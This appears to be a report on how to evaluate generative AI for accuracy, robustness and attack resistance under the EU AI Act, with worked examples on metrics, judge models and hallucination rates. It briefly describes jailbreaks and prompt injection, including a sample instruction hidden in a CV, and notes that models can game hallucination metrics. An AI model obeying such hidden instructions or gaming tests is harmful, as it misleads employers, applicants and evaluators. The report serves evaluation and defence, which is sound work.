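# Evaluating generative AI for accuracy, robustness, reproducibility and resistance to attack under EU rules

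## What the EU criterion asks and where it came from

In 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI). The second is technical robustness and safety, which this report calls "the criterion". It has four parts: resilience to attack, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, accuracy, and reliability together with reproducibility. The criterion began as voluntary guidance, but much of it is now in the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

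When the expert group was writing, the typical AI product classified things, such as whether a scan showed a tumour or a payment looked fraudulent. The systems most people now encounter generate text, images or actions on a computer. All four parts of the criterion still make sense for these systems, but testers have to decide again what counts as a correct answer, a successful attack or a repeated result, and the AI Act leaves most of those decisions open.

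### The four parts and their definitions

The criterion comes from the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the European Commission published. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body the Commission had set up in June 2018, wrote them. The group's draft of December 2018 gave trustworthy AI only two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. It included robustness because people with good intentions can still do harm if they have not mastered the technology. The draft received more than 500 comments. The final version of 8 April 2019 has three components (AI should be lawful, ethical and robust) and the seven requirements, including this criterion. The other six concern human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability.

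In the guidelines, resilience to attack means protection against people who exploit a system's weaknesses. They may target the training data, the model, or the hardware and software it runs on. A fallback plan is a safeguard for when the system fails. For example, the system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before continuing.

The guidelines define accuracy as a system's ability to make correct judgements, such as sorting information into the proper categories, or to make correct predictions, recommendations or decisions. If occasional errors are unavoidable, the system should be able to indicate how likely they are. A reliable system works properly with a range of inputs and in a range of situations. Reproducibility describes whether an AI experiment shows the same behaviour when repeated under the same conditions.

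Reliability and reproducibility share a heading but call for opposite tests. A tester checks reliability by varying the input to see whether quality holds up, and reproducibility by keeping everything fixed to see whether the behaviour recurs. A reproducible system can still be wrong, like a calculator that always gives 5 for 2 + 2. The word "experiment" can refer to a system's answer to one question or to a whole test with its final score, and for a generative model one can be much more reproducible than the other.

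The guidelines came with a trial checklist. Companies and others tested it in the second half of 2019, and the group held fifty in-depth interviews about it. The revised version appeared in July 2020 as the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). ALTAI turns the definitions into questions that an organisation can use to assess itself. These include whether it has red-teamed the system (had people play the attacker to find weak points), whether it has tested its fallback plans and decided who may trigger them, what happens to results that the system marks as low-confidence, and how long users will receive security updates. Another question is whether the organisation has a way to tell when a system has changed so much that it needs a new review. This is already a problem for any product whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months.

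ALTAI's glossary also refines two of the definitions. A reliable system must also behave as expected on inputs that appeared in neither its training nor its tests, which is a harder standard than working in a range of situations. Reproducibility becomes a matter of degree, defined as the "closeness" of two results from the same input and method. This suits generative models better than the 2019 wording, since two answers can differ in every sentence and still agree in substance.

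ALTAI contains no numbers and does not suggest how accurate a system must be or how close two results must be. It is also a self-assessment, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI expressly declined to guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements.

### From guidance to law

The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 still placed resilience to attack under "robustness and accuracy". Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) report in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act was the first official document to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate. The proposal placed resilience to attack under cybersecurity.

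Robustness therefore has a narrower meaning in the Act than in the guidelines. It covers errors, faults and unintended changes, while deliberate attacks fall under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both, and "adversarial robustness" when they mean attacks. A "robustness" score in a paper may therefore bear on either legal duty, and readers have to check what the testers did. The Act is not entirely consistent either, because Recital 27, part of its explanatory preamble, refers back to the 2019 guidelines and lists resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance under "technical robustness".

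The split by intention also fits poorly with other EU law. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 covers accidental causes of harm as well as malicious ones, but a certificate under it can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. Nolte and colleagues see this as a source of regulatory ambiguity. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. How much this shows about the security of a language-model product depends largely on how closely an assessment under that general product law examines attacks specific to AI.

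In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission said the accuracy requirement was aimed at substandard operators, who would have to improve their procedures. It acknowledged that a business would have to make its product work even without the requirement.

Two articles now carry the criterion. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, meaning systems used in areas or products that the Act lists, such as recruitment or medical devices. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable of the models that can serve many different tasks. The 2019 parts fared unevenly between them:

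| Part of the criterion | Article 15 (high-risk AI systems) | Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack | Under cybersecurity: systems must be "resilient" against unauthorised third parties | Adversarial testing, and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity |
| Fallback plan | Backup or fail-safe plans, as one possible means to robustness | Not named |
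| Accuracy | An "appropriate level", which the provider declares in the instructions for use | Not named |
| Reliability | Under robustness: "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Not named |
| Reproducibility | Not named | Not named |

The demand for a fallback plan has weakened the most. It was a separate demand in 2019, but in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, robustness "may" be achieved through technical redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

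The rules kept the accuracy requirement intact but did not define accuracy. The provider, meaning the company that develops a system and places it on the market, chooses the metric and declares the result. An annex on technical documentation gives more detail. As Nolte and colleagues read it, the provider should measure accuracy for the system's intended purpose, both overall and separately for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. The documents should therefore show if a CV-screening tool does well on average but badly on applicants over fifty.

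Article 15's list of attacks covers data poisoning (tampering with training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues could not match to anything in the technical literature. The list omits the two attacks that dominate the testing of generative models, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The list is open-ended, so omitting these attacks does not exclude them, and Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks under cybersecurity.

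Prompt injection fits the wording of Article 15 more easily than jailbreaking does. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", and a job applicant who hides "rank this candidate first" in white type on a CV is plainly a third party to the employer's screening tool. A jailbreak usually comes from the system's own user, who is authorised to use it. The case for covering jailbreaks is clearer for general-purpose models, because the recital that explains Article 55's security duty mentions the circumvention of safety measures.

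Article 15 drops reproducibility entirely, and the 2026 amendments left the article unchanged. The amendments did add the word "reproducible" to the Act's ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban depends on whether such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design. There, "reproducible" means that a user can get the result again, which has little to do with the scientific sense used in 2019.

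The closest Article 15 comes to requiring reproducibility is its requirement that systems "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The Act defines neither "consistently" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues suggest a reading based on machine-learning practice, in which a system is consistent if a metric such as accuracy varies little over time. On that reading, consistency is much weaker than reproducibility. A chatbot can answer 90% of questions correctly in both January and June, and still give the same person two contradictory answers on the same afternoon. Conversely, a system that never varies its answers will become less accurate on current tax rates as soon as parliament changes them. The Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary 2025 code for general-purpose AI, does mention reproducibility, but as a quality that providers' tests should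 have.

### Who has to comply, and from when

Article 15 does not apply to anyone yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 2026, postponed it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas the Act lists, including education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products under existing EU safety law or safety components of such products. The stated reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to apply the rules were late.

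A system whose first unit reached the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The recital on this rule does not address whether putting a new language model in an old product counts as a significant design change. For products under sectoral safety law, the Commission may limit how Article 15 applies where that law already protects people at least as well.

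The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

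Article 55 has no counterpart to the robustness duty. Nolte and colleagues found that neither the article nor its recital deals with unintentional causes of failure. The Act does not explain the omission, but they suspect it resulted from the politics of the negotiations, since general-purpose models were not in the 2021 draft and entered the text late, under heavy media attention. The duty to reduce systemic risks may fill part of the gap, but only for failures with systemic consequences. A model that gives worse answers when a question contains a typing error will rarely cause such consequences.

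Three cases show how the two routes divide the field.

A chatbot for general use is not a high-risk system unless its provider intends it for one of the listed purposes. Article 15 therefore does not apply to it, and the Act's main requirement is transparency, such as making sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Neither Article 15 nor this transparency requirement obliges the provider to reach or publish any level of accuracy in the chatbot's answers. If a company turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool, that company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The chatbot's maker must then help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

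A CV-screening tool built on a language model is a clear example of a high-risk system, because employment is one of the listed areas. From 2 December 2027, its provider will have to meet Article 15 for the tool as a whole and declare the tool's own accuracy. A good score published by the model's developer for the model alone is not enough to meet these requirements. The provider will often still depend on that developer, and the amended Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

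Article 55 applies to the model underlying both products if the model carries systemic risk, regardless of which product uses it. Otherwise, neither article applies to the model itself. A company that makes both the model and the screening tool has to satisfy both articles. If the work is split between two companies, the duty of robustness falls on the one that builds the tool, even though it cannot retrain the model.

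### How a generative model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a random draw picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the whole computation runs again for the next. The random draw is called sampling. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

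$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5 the favourite rises to 87%, and at 2 it falls to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero the top-scoring token wins practically every time, which in principle removes the chance element.

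Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely token sampled near the beginning can change the rest of an answer. A model that happens to open with "Yes" will go on to argue for yes. For any given question, the model has a probability distribution over possible answers, and a single run gives the tester one sample from it.

Image generators also involve chance, since many of them start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture. In an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, the model writes some of its text as commands. Software runs these commands and returns the results to the model as new input, so a small difference in wording can lead the agent to delete a different file.

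The model is only the part that turns input into scores. The system is everything a user deals with: the model, the instructions the provider places before each conversation, the temperature and other settings, any database or web search it can consult, filters on input and output, and the interface. The AI Act makes the same distinction and treats a model as one component of a system. Nolte and colleagues point out that most machine-learning research tests models, while Article 15 applies to systems. They read the article as requiring an assessment of each component, from which the assessment of the whole system follows.

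That last step is less simple than it sounds, as they partly concede when they mention interdependencies between technical solutions. A filter may catch most of the harmful output that a weak model lets through, and adding web search may expose the system to prompt injection that the model alone never faced. A test result is therefore meaningful under Article 15 only if the tester runs the test on the system as sold, with its actual instructions and settings. Under Article 55 the tester evaluates the model itself, but still has to put some system around it to get an answer.

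### Why tests for classifiers do not carry over

Nearly every established way of testing AI was developed for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The tester collects inputs whose correct labels people have already determined, and accuracy is the share that the classifier labels correctly. To test robustness, the tester blurs images or adds noise, assuming the correct label stays the same, and measures how far accuracy drops. To test resistance to attack, an adversary alters a few pixels, and the attack succeeds if the classifier's label changes. Reproducibility hardly needs a test, since a fixed classifier normally gives the same label to the same input.

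All of this assumes that each input has one right label, but many different summaries would be acceptable responses to a request such as "summarise this contract". A summary can contain one wrong sentence among nine correct ones, or be accurate throughout but omit the clause that matters most. A person or another model has to judge it, so the score depends on the judge as well as on the system. A language model can also decline to answer, which a simple count of right and wrong labels doesn't capture.

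The problems with measuring accuracy also affect the other parts of the criterion. If a tester rewords a question and the answer changes, the cause may be the new wording or the randomness in how the model generates answers, and the tester can't tell which from one run of each version. Testers also have to define a successful attack, because a chatbot doesn't output a fixed label that an attacker could change. They could count any reply other than a refusal, or only a reply that would really help someone do harm.

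The EU's own texts partly assume that the system is a classifier. ALTAI recommends monitoring false positives and false negatives, which presuppose a yes-or-no question, and describes model evasion as an input that looks normal to a person "but is wrongly classified". Its question about low-confidence results assumes that a system reports how sure it is of its output. A language model computes probabilities for tokens rather than for the truth of a statement, so a popular misconception with one stock phrasing may get a higher probability than any single wording of a true statement that could be worded in twenty ways.

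Some generative products also classify. If the CV-screening tool returns "invite" or "reject", a tester can count its errors as with any classifier, provided someone can say which applicants deserved an invitation. The paragraph the tool writes to explain a rejection needs a different kind of test.

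## Measuring the accuracy of open-ended answers

Under Article 15(3) of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems choose the metric for the accuracy they declare. Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate", but no provider has to use them. This freedom matters more for a system that writes text than for a classifier, because two defensible metrics can give very different percentages for the same thousand answers.

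### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest method is exact match, in which a program compares the system's answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong. This works for multiple-choice questions, although a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. It also works for some numbers, but it fails when a correct answer can take more than one form, such as "€1500" and "1,500 euros". Many testers therefore have a language model check whether the two answers mean the same thing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, does this for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard academic questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). This method handles differences in wording, but it still requires a single short correct answer, which a request to summarise a contract doesn't have.

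If the output is a program or a series of actions, the tester can run it and mark each check on the result as pass or fail. Nobody has to judge the wording, but the checks only catch problems the tester anticipated. For example, an agent asked to update a customer's address might also delete her order history, which a check of the address alone would miss. AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks in simulated business software, therefore uses two kinds of check. Objectives are conditions the agent must make true, and guardrails are conditions that are true at the start and must stay true. An agent that breaks a guardrail scores zero for the task. Code can also pass every test and still be too messy to keep, so FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, combines tests with written criteria to estimate whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.

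A list of such criteria is called a rubric. An expert writes it for a particular task ("states the notice period", "mentions the penalty clause"), and a grader marks the answer as passing or failing each item. HealthBench, for example, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. An answer gets no credit for a good point that the rubric's author did not foresee. Long answers also have more chances to meet a criterion, and Artificial Analysis adjusts its HealthBench scores for length.

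The tester then has to combine the passes and fails into one figure, and the method used can change the result more than the grading does. GDP.pdf, a test on long professional documents, has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task. Suppose a system meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but it meets all 13 criteria in only about half of the tasks, and its provider could truthfully declare either figure.

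People can apply a rubric, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model as the judge. The judge receives the question, one or two answers and some instructions, and returns a pass or fail, a score, or a preference between the two answers. It can handle any kind of text, but its mistakes are hard to notice because wrong verdicts look the same as correct ones.

Some of these mistakes occur because the judge cannot see the cited sources. In AA-Briefcase, a set of simulated office projects, the judges see the finished work but not the outside sources it cites, and their instructions are not to fail an item merely because they cannot check a source. A false statement with a well-formed footnote can therefore pass. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark from research institutes in Switzerland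 and Germany that tests for this kind of error. Various models were given 950 questions on law, medicine, research and programming, and another model asked two follow-up questions each time. The researchers checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate at which sources failed to support its claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. These rates are dated because newer models have replaced Opus 4.5, but a judge that never opens the sources would also miss unsupported claims in a newer model's work. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work, avoids the problem by comparing every document with the source files, and a document with one material invention gets no credit.

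### How far to trust a model as judge

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges, collecting about 541,000 verdicts in March and April 2026. They compared the verdicts with the labels in three benchmarks, where each item is a pair of answers and the label shows which is better. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, labelled with the preferences of human experts, who could also call a tie. JudgeBench has 350 items, and its labels mark the objectively correct answer. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. For some tests, Norman and colleagues also repeated each item three to five times and swapped the order of the two answers.

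Testers usually report how often a judge agrees with people. This flatters the judge, since one that flips a coin between two answers will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best judge on MT-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Across all 21 judges, the gap between the two measures averaged 38.6 percentage points.

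Chance explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance. With two equally common verdicts, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties, and the much lower reported kappa probably also reflects the judges' performance on those pairs. On RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, the same judge agreed with the labels 95.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.90, close to what the same calculation gives. The judges thus seem fairly good at picking a clear winner and much worse at recognising that two answers are equally good. People also disagree with each other about these answers, so no judge could agree with everyone. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that human agreement on MT-Bench is about 81%.

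The judges differed most on JudgeBench, where they had to pick the correct answer. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that shares people's taste in chat replies may still be bad at spotting errors. The top three judges on JudgeBench all dated from February 2026, but GPT-5.4-mini, released a month later, reached only 0.37.

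A judge can also be consistent but biased. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts each time (a reliability above 0.95) but tended to favour an answer because of its position. Since the researchers presented each pair in both orders, an unbiased judge would have chosen the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B differed from that share by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same family as Flash, differed by only 0.2. None of the 21 judges had more than a tiny preference for longer answers, a bias that had been large in studies from 2023.

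*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that, at a temperature of 1, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while two different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Averaging repeated verdicts from the same judge therefore leaves much of the error in place. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) likewise reports that a judge's verdicts can be very stable and still agree poorly with human ratings.

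Precise rubrics can produce much better agreement. In *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, a security expert and three judge models used the same rubric to grade a sample of the agents' work, covering 60 checkpoints with ten runs for each. The expert did not see the models' scores. The weighted kappa was 0.94, and the scores differed by at most one point for 98% of the checkpoints. Weighted kappa penalises near misses only lightly, and one expert is a limited basis for comparison, but the agreement is still far higher than anything on MT-Bench. A likely reason is that graders using the rubric decide whether the agent did a particular thing, while graders on MT-Bench decide which of two answers is better.

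Many testers now use a panel of judges from different companies, so that no model has an advantage with a judge from its own family. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis assigns each rubric item to one judge from a panel of three, and that judge grades the item for every model. This treats all the tested models alike, but it does not correct the judge's mistakes, as a majority vote might. That may be enough for ranking models, but it is less satisfactory for declaring a level of accuracy under Article 15, because the level itself has to be right.

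### Being right and knowing when to decline

All of these methods can mark an answer as right or wrong, but a language model can also say that it does not know. Accuracy, as the share of all questions answered correctly, treats an honest "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as the same failure. The hallucination rate separates them:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}$$

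Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 600 |
| Wrong | 236 | 16 |
| Declined | 164 | 384 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 4% |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 28% | 3% |

The models are equally accurate, but anyone relying on Model A will get false answers almost fifteen times as often. The last row is there to prevent a common misreading of the hallucination rate. A rate of 59% means that the model gives a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it fails to give the correct one, not that 59% of all its answers are false. The rate needs to appear next to accuracy because a model can easily game it, scoring a perfect 0% by declining every question.

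The best-known test of this kind is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis. It has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which models answer from memory, without web search. Partly correct answers count in the denominator, so the published hallucination rates are slightly lower than the simple formula would give. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, lists the lowest rates in October 2026 as 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm's October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. Its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. The two models in the invented table have the same hallucination rates as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

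Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in the October results, answering 68% of questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in which wrong answers count against correct ones and declining to answer carries no penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon led on that score with 54, while Fable 5.1 had 46. If the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of all questions incorrectly. On the same assumption, and given Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, Carbon answered about 59% correctly and under 5% incorrectly.

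On these figures, Carbon is a better choice than Fable 5.1 whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz might prefer Fable 5.1, but in medicine or recruitment the harm from an error is almost certainly above that threshold.

These rates can change quickly from one model to the next. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. If a provider declares a figure for a product and then replaces the model inside it, the declared figure may be much too high or too low.

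### Calibration

A system can also answer every question and state how confident it is, which is close to what the 2019 guidelines asked for. The stated confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

To measure this, a tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and compares the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

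$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

In this formula, $n_b$ is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc(*b*) is the share of correct answers in the group and conf(*b*) is its average confidence. Suppose a system gives 700 answers with 90% confidence, of which 560 (80%) are correct, and 300 answers with 50% confidence, of which 150 (50%) are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 percentage points in the first group and equals it in the second, so the error is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 percentage points.

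A system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. For example, a system that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has a calibration error of zero. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The system that always reports 60% scores 0.24. A second system with the same accuracy might report 90% confidence on 600 questions and get 540 right, and report 15% on the other 400 and get 60 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores about 0.11 because its confidence better distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

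The tester first has to decide how to measure a language model's confidence in an answer. The model can state a percentage as part of its answer, or the tester can ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree in substance. The two methods can give different results, and the second will assign high confidence to a common error if the model repeats it every time.

Good calibration also gives the provider a principled way to set the point at which a system declines. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer costs *w*, answering pays off only when the probability *p* of being correct satisfies

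$$p - w(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer when its confidence is above 50%. If an error does nine times as much harm, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. A provider can build this threshold into the product around the model without retraining the model.

### Test questions in the training data

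All these figures assume that the test questions are new to the system. Language models are trained on huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which can easily include published test questions and their answers. This is called contamination, and it can inflate the declared accuracy. For example, if a system gets 70% of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test questions from its training data, it will score 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100% = 76% on the test, while a customer whose questions are all new will still get 70%.

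A company that holds the training data can search it for the test questions, although a simple search will miss translations and paraphrases. Everyone else has to look for indirect signs, such as a higher score on questions that were public before the model was trained than on similar questions that were not. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its AA-Omniscience questions, keeps others private, and compares scores on the two sets. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, the net scores of 86 models were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated (0.991). The comparison therefore showed no sign of general contamination, and made it unlikely that any one model had a large hidden advantage. It would not detect a leak that affected both sets equally, which is possible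 because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet sends the private questions to its provider.

Testers can also write new questions from material too recent to have been in the training data. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company was concerned that exposure to older flaws had affected such results, so it built a second version of the test from flaws of the three preceding months. A provider of a high-risk system can do the same with its customers' material, for example by testing a CV-screening tool on applications written after the model's training ended.

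### What the Spanish guide recommends

The most detailed official advice on the accuracy requirement comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency, which published Guide 9, on accuracy, in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). The guide is part of a series that grew out of a Spanish pilot for testing AI under supervision. It is not binding, and is meant to help providers until harmonised standards (the European technical standards that give a presumption of compliance) are ready.

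AESIA tells providers to choose metrics based on the system's intended purpose and the risks to people identified in their risk analysis, and to document their reasons. It uses "accuracy" broadly; according to a translation note, the Spanish word also covers performance in general. On that reading, a rubric score or a hallucination rate could serve as an accuracy metric under Article 15.

The two worked examples in the guide are more traditional. One is a system that detects false complaints to the authorities. Its provider picks the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen false complaint a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The other example is a system that ranks employees for promotion, and its metric is discounted cumulative gain:

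$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is the relevance, or merit, of the person in place *i* on the list. A strong candidate counts in full in first place but only half in third.

Both metrics would work for part of a generative product. If a CV-screening tool built on a language model produces a ranked list, discounted cumulative gain measures that list as well as it measures one from any older system. Neither metric fits the paragraph in which the tool explains a rejection, because that paragraph is not a score or a ranking. The examples also don't include a system that may decline to answer.

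In its advice on benchmarks, AESIA recommends testing language models with metrics specific to the task, such as translation, reading comprehension or summarising, and it names LSTM, BERT and the first GPT models as baselines. These systems are so far behind current ones that beating them proves almost nothing, although AESIA also says that benchmarks need updating as the field advances. For image generators, it lists metrics of photorealism and variety. These don't measure whether a picture shows what the user asked for, which is closer to what accuracy would mean for most products.

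The procedural advice carries over better. AESIA wants providers to keep test data strictly separate from training data and not to use test data to tune the system. In the complaints example, the provider computes a digital fingerprint of each text and checks that none appears in both sets. A company that builds a product on someone else's language model can run this check on its own data but not on the model's training data. Even with full access, the check would miss near-copies, because changing a single comma changes the fingerprint. A provider that keeps rewriting the product's instructions until the test score goes up has also tuned the system on the test data, even if it never retrained the model.

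Two further recommendations suit generative systems. The first is that each output should ideally come with a measure of its uncertainty, which would make calibration part of the accuracy documentation. The second is that the provider should supply a way to alert a person if the system cannot guarantee its minimum accuracy. A system can do this by declining to answer and passing the case to a recruiter. A metric that counted every such case as an error would discourage this behaviour.

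### What an honest declaration would contain

Recital 74 of the AI Act, which AESIA quotes, urges providers to communicate performance information clearly and without misleading statements. A percentage alone can hardly meet that standard for a generative system.

The declaration should first identify the product version, the underlying model, and the settings the provider tested, such as the effort level and access to web search. It needs a date, and older figures should stay available. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that the company had changed its published figures for the model and continued to do so after the launch. A correction may be justified, but a customer who bought a product because of the old figure should be able to find out what changed.

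The provider should also report whether the test questions resemble real use, whether they could have been in the model's training data, and who or what marked the answers. If a model marked them, the provider should report how well its marks agreed with people's on a sample from the same task, corrected for chance. A judge model's good record on another benchmark is weak evidence. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, dropped from fifth place to twentieth.

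The results should give the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers, since a reader can calculate every rate in this section from them. They should also include error bars, separate figures for the groups of people for whom the Act requires them, and calibration if the product displays confidence.

For the explanations written by a CV-screening tool, such a declaration might read as follows (all details are invented):

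> In October 2027 we tested version 3.2, with the model and settings that customers receive, on 1,000 applications in Spanish and German, all written after the model's training ended. The tool wrote 920 explanations and passed 80 cases to a recruiter. The CV supported every statement in 880 of the explanations, and the other 40 contained at least one unsupported statement. A language model marked the explanations. Two recruiters independently marked 200 of them, and the model's agreement with the recruiters had a kappa of 0.81. Among applicants over fifty, 7% of the explanations contained an unsupported statement, compared with 4% overall. We did not test whether the explanations left out important facts.

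The provider could use the same results to advertise an accuracy of 88%, or 96% if it counted only the explanations that the tool wrote. The hallucination rate is 33%, because the tool gave a wrong explanation in 40 of the 120 cases where it did not give a correct one. Employers who see the counts can tell that all three figures describe the same test, and that about one in 23 explanations given to applicants will include a claim that the CV does not support.

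## Measuring robustness to ordinary changes in input

An accuracy figure holds only for inputs like those in the test. Someone who asks about housing benefit on a phone, in a hurry and in a second language, writes differently from the person who drafted the test questions. Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it does not specify which changes in input a system must withstand or how far its performance may fall.

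### Robustness of what, and to what

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness has no usable meaning until the provider specifies what must stay stable and under which changes. They start from the common idea that small changes in a robust model's input cause only small changes in its output. This idea doesn't specify which changes count as small or which outputs matter. Both depend on the system's purpose, the data it handles and the kind of model it contains.

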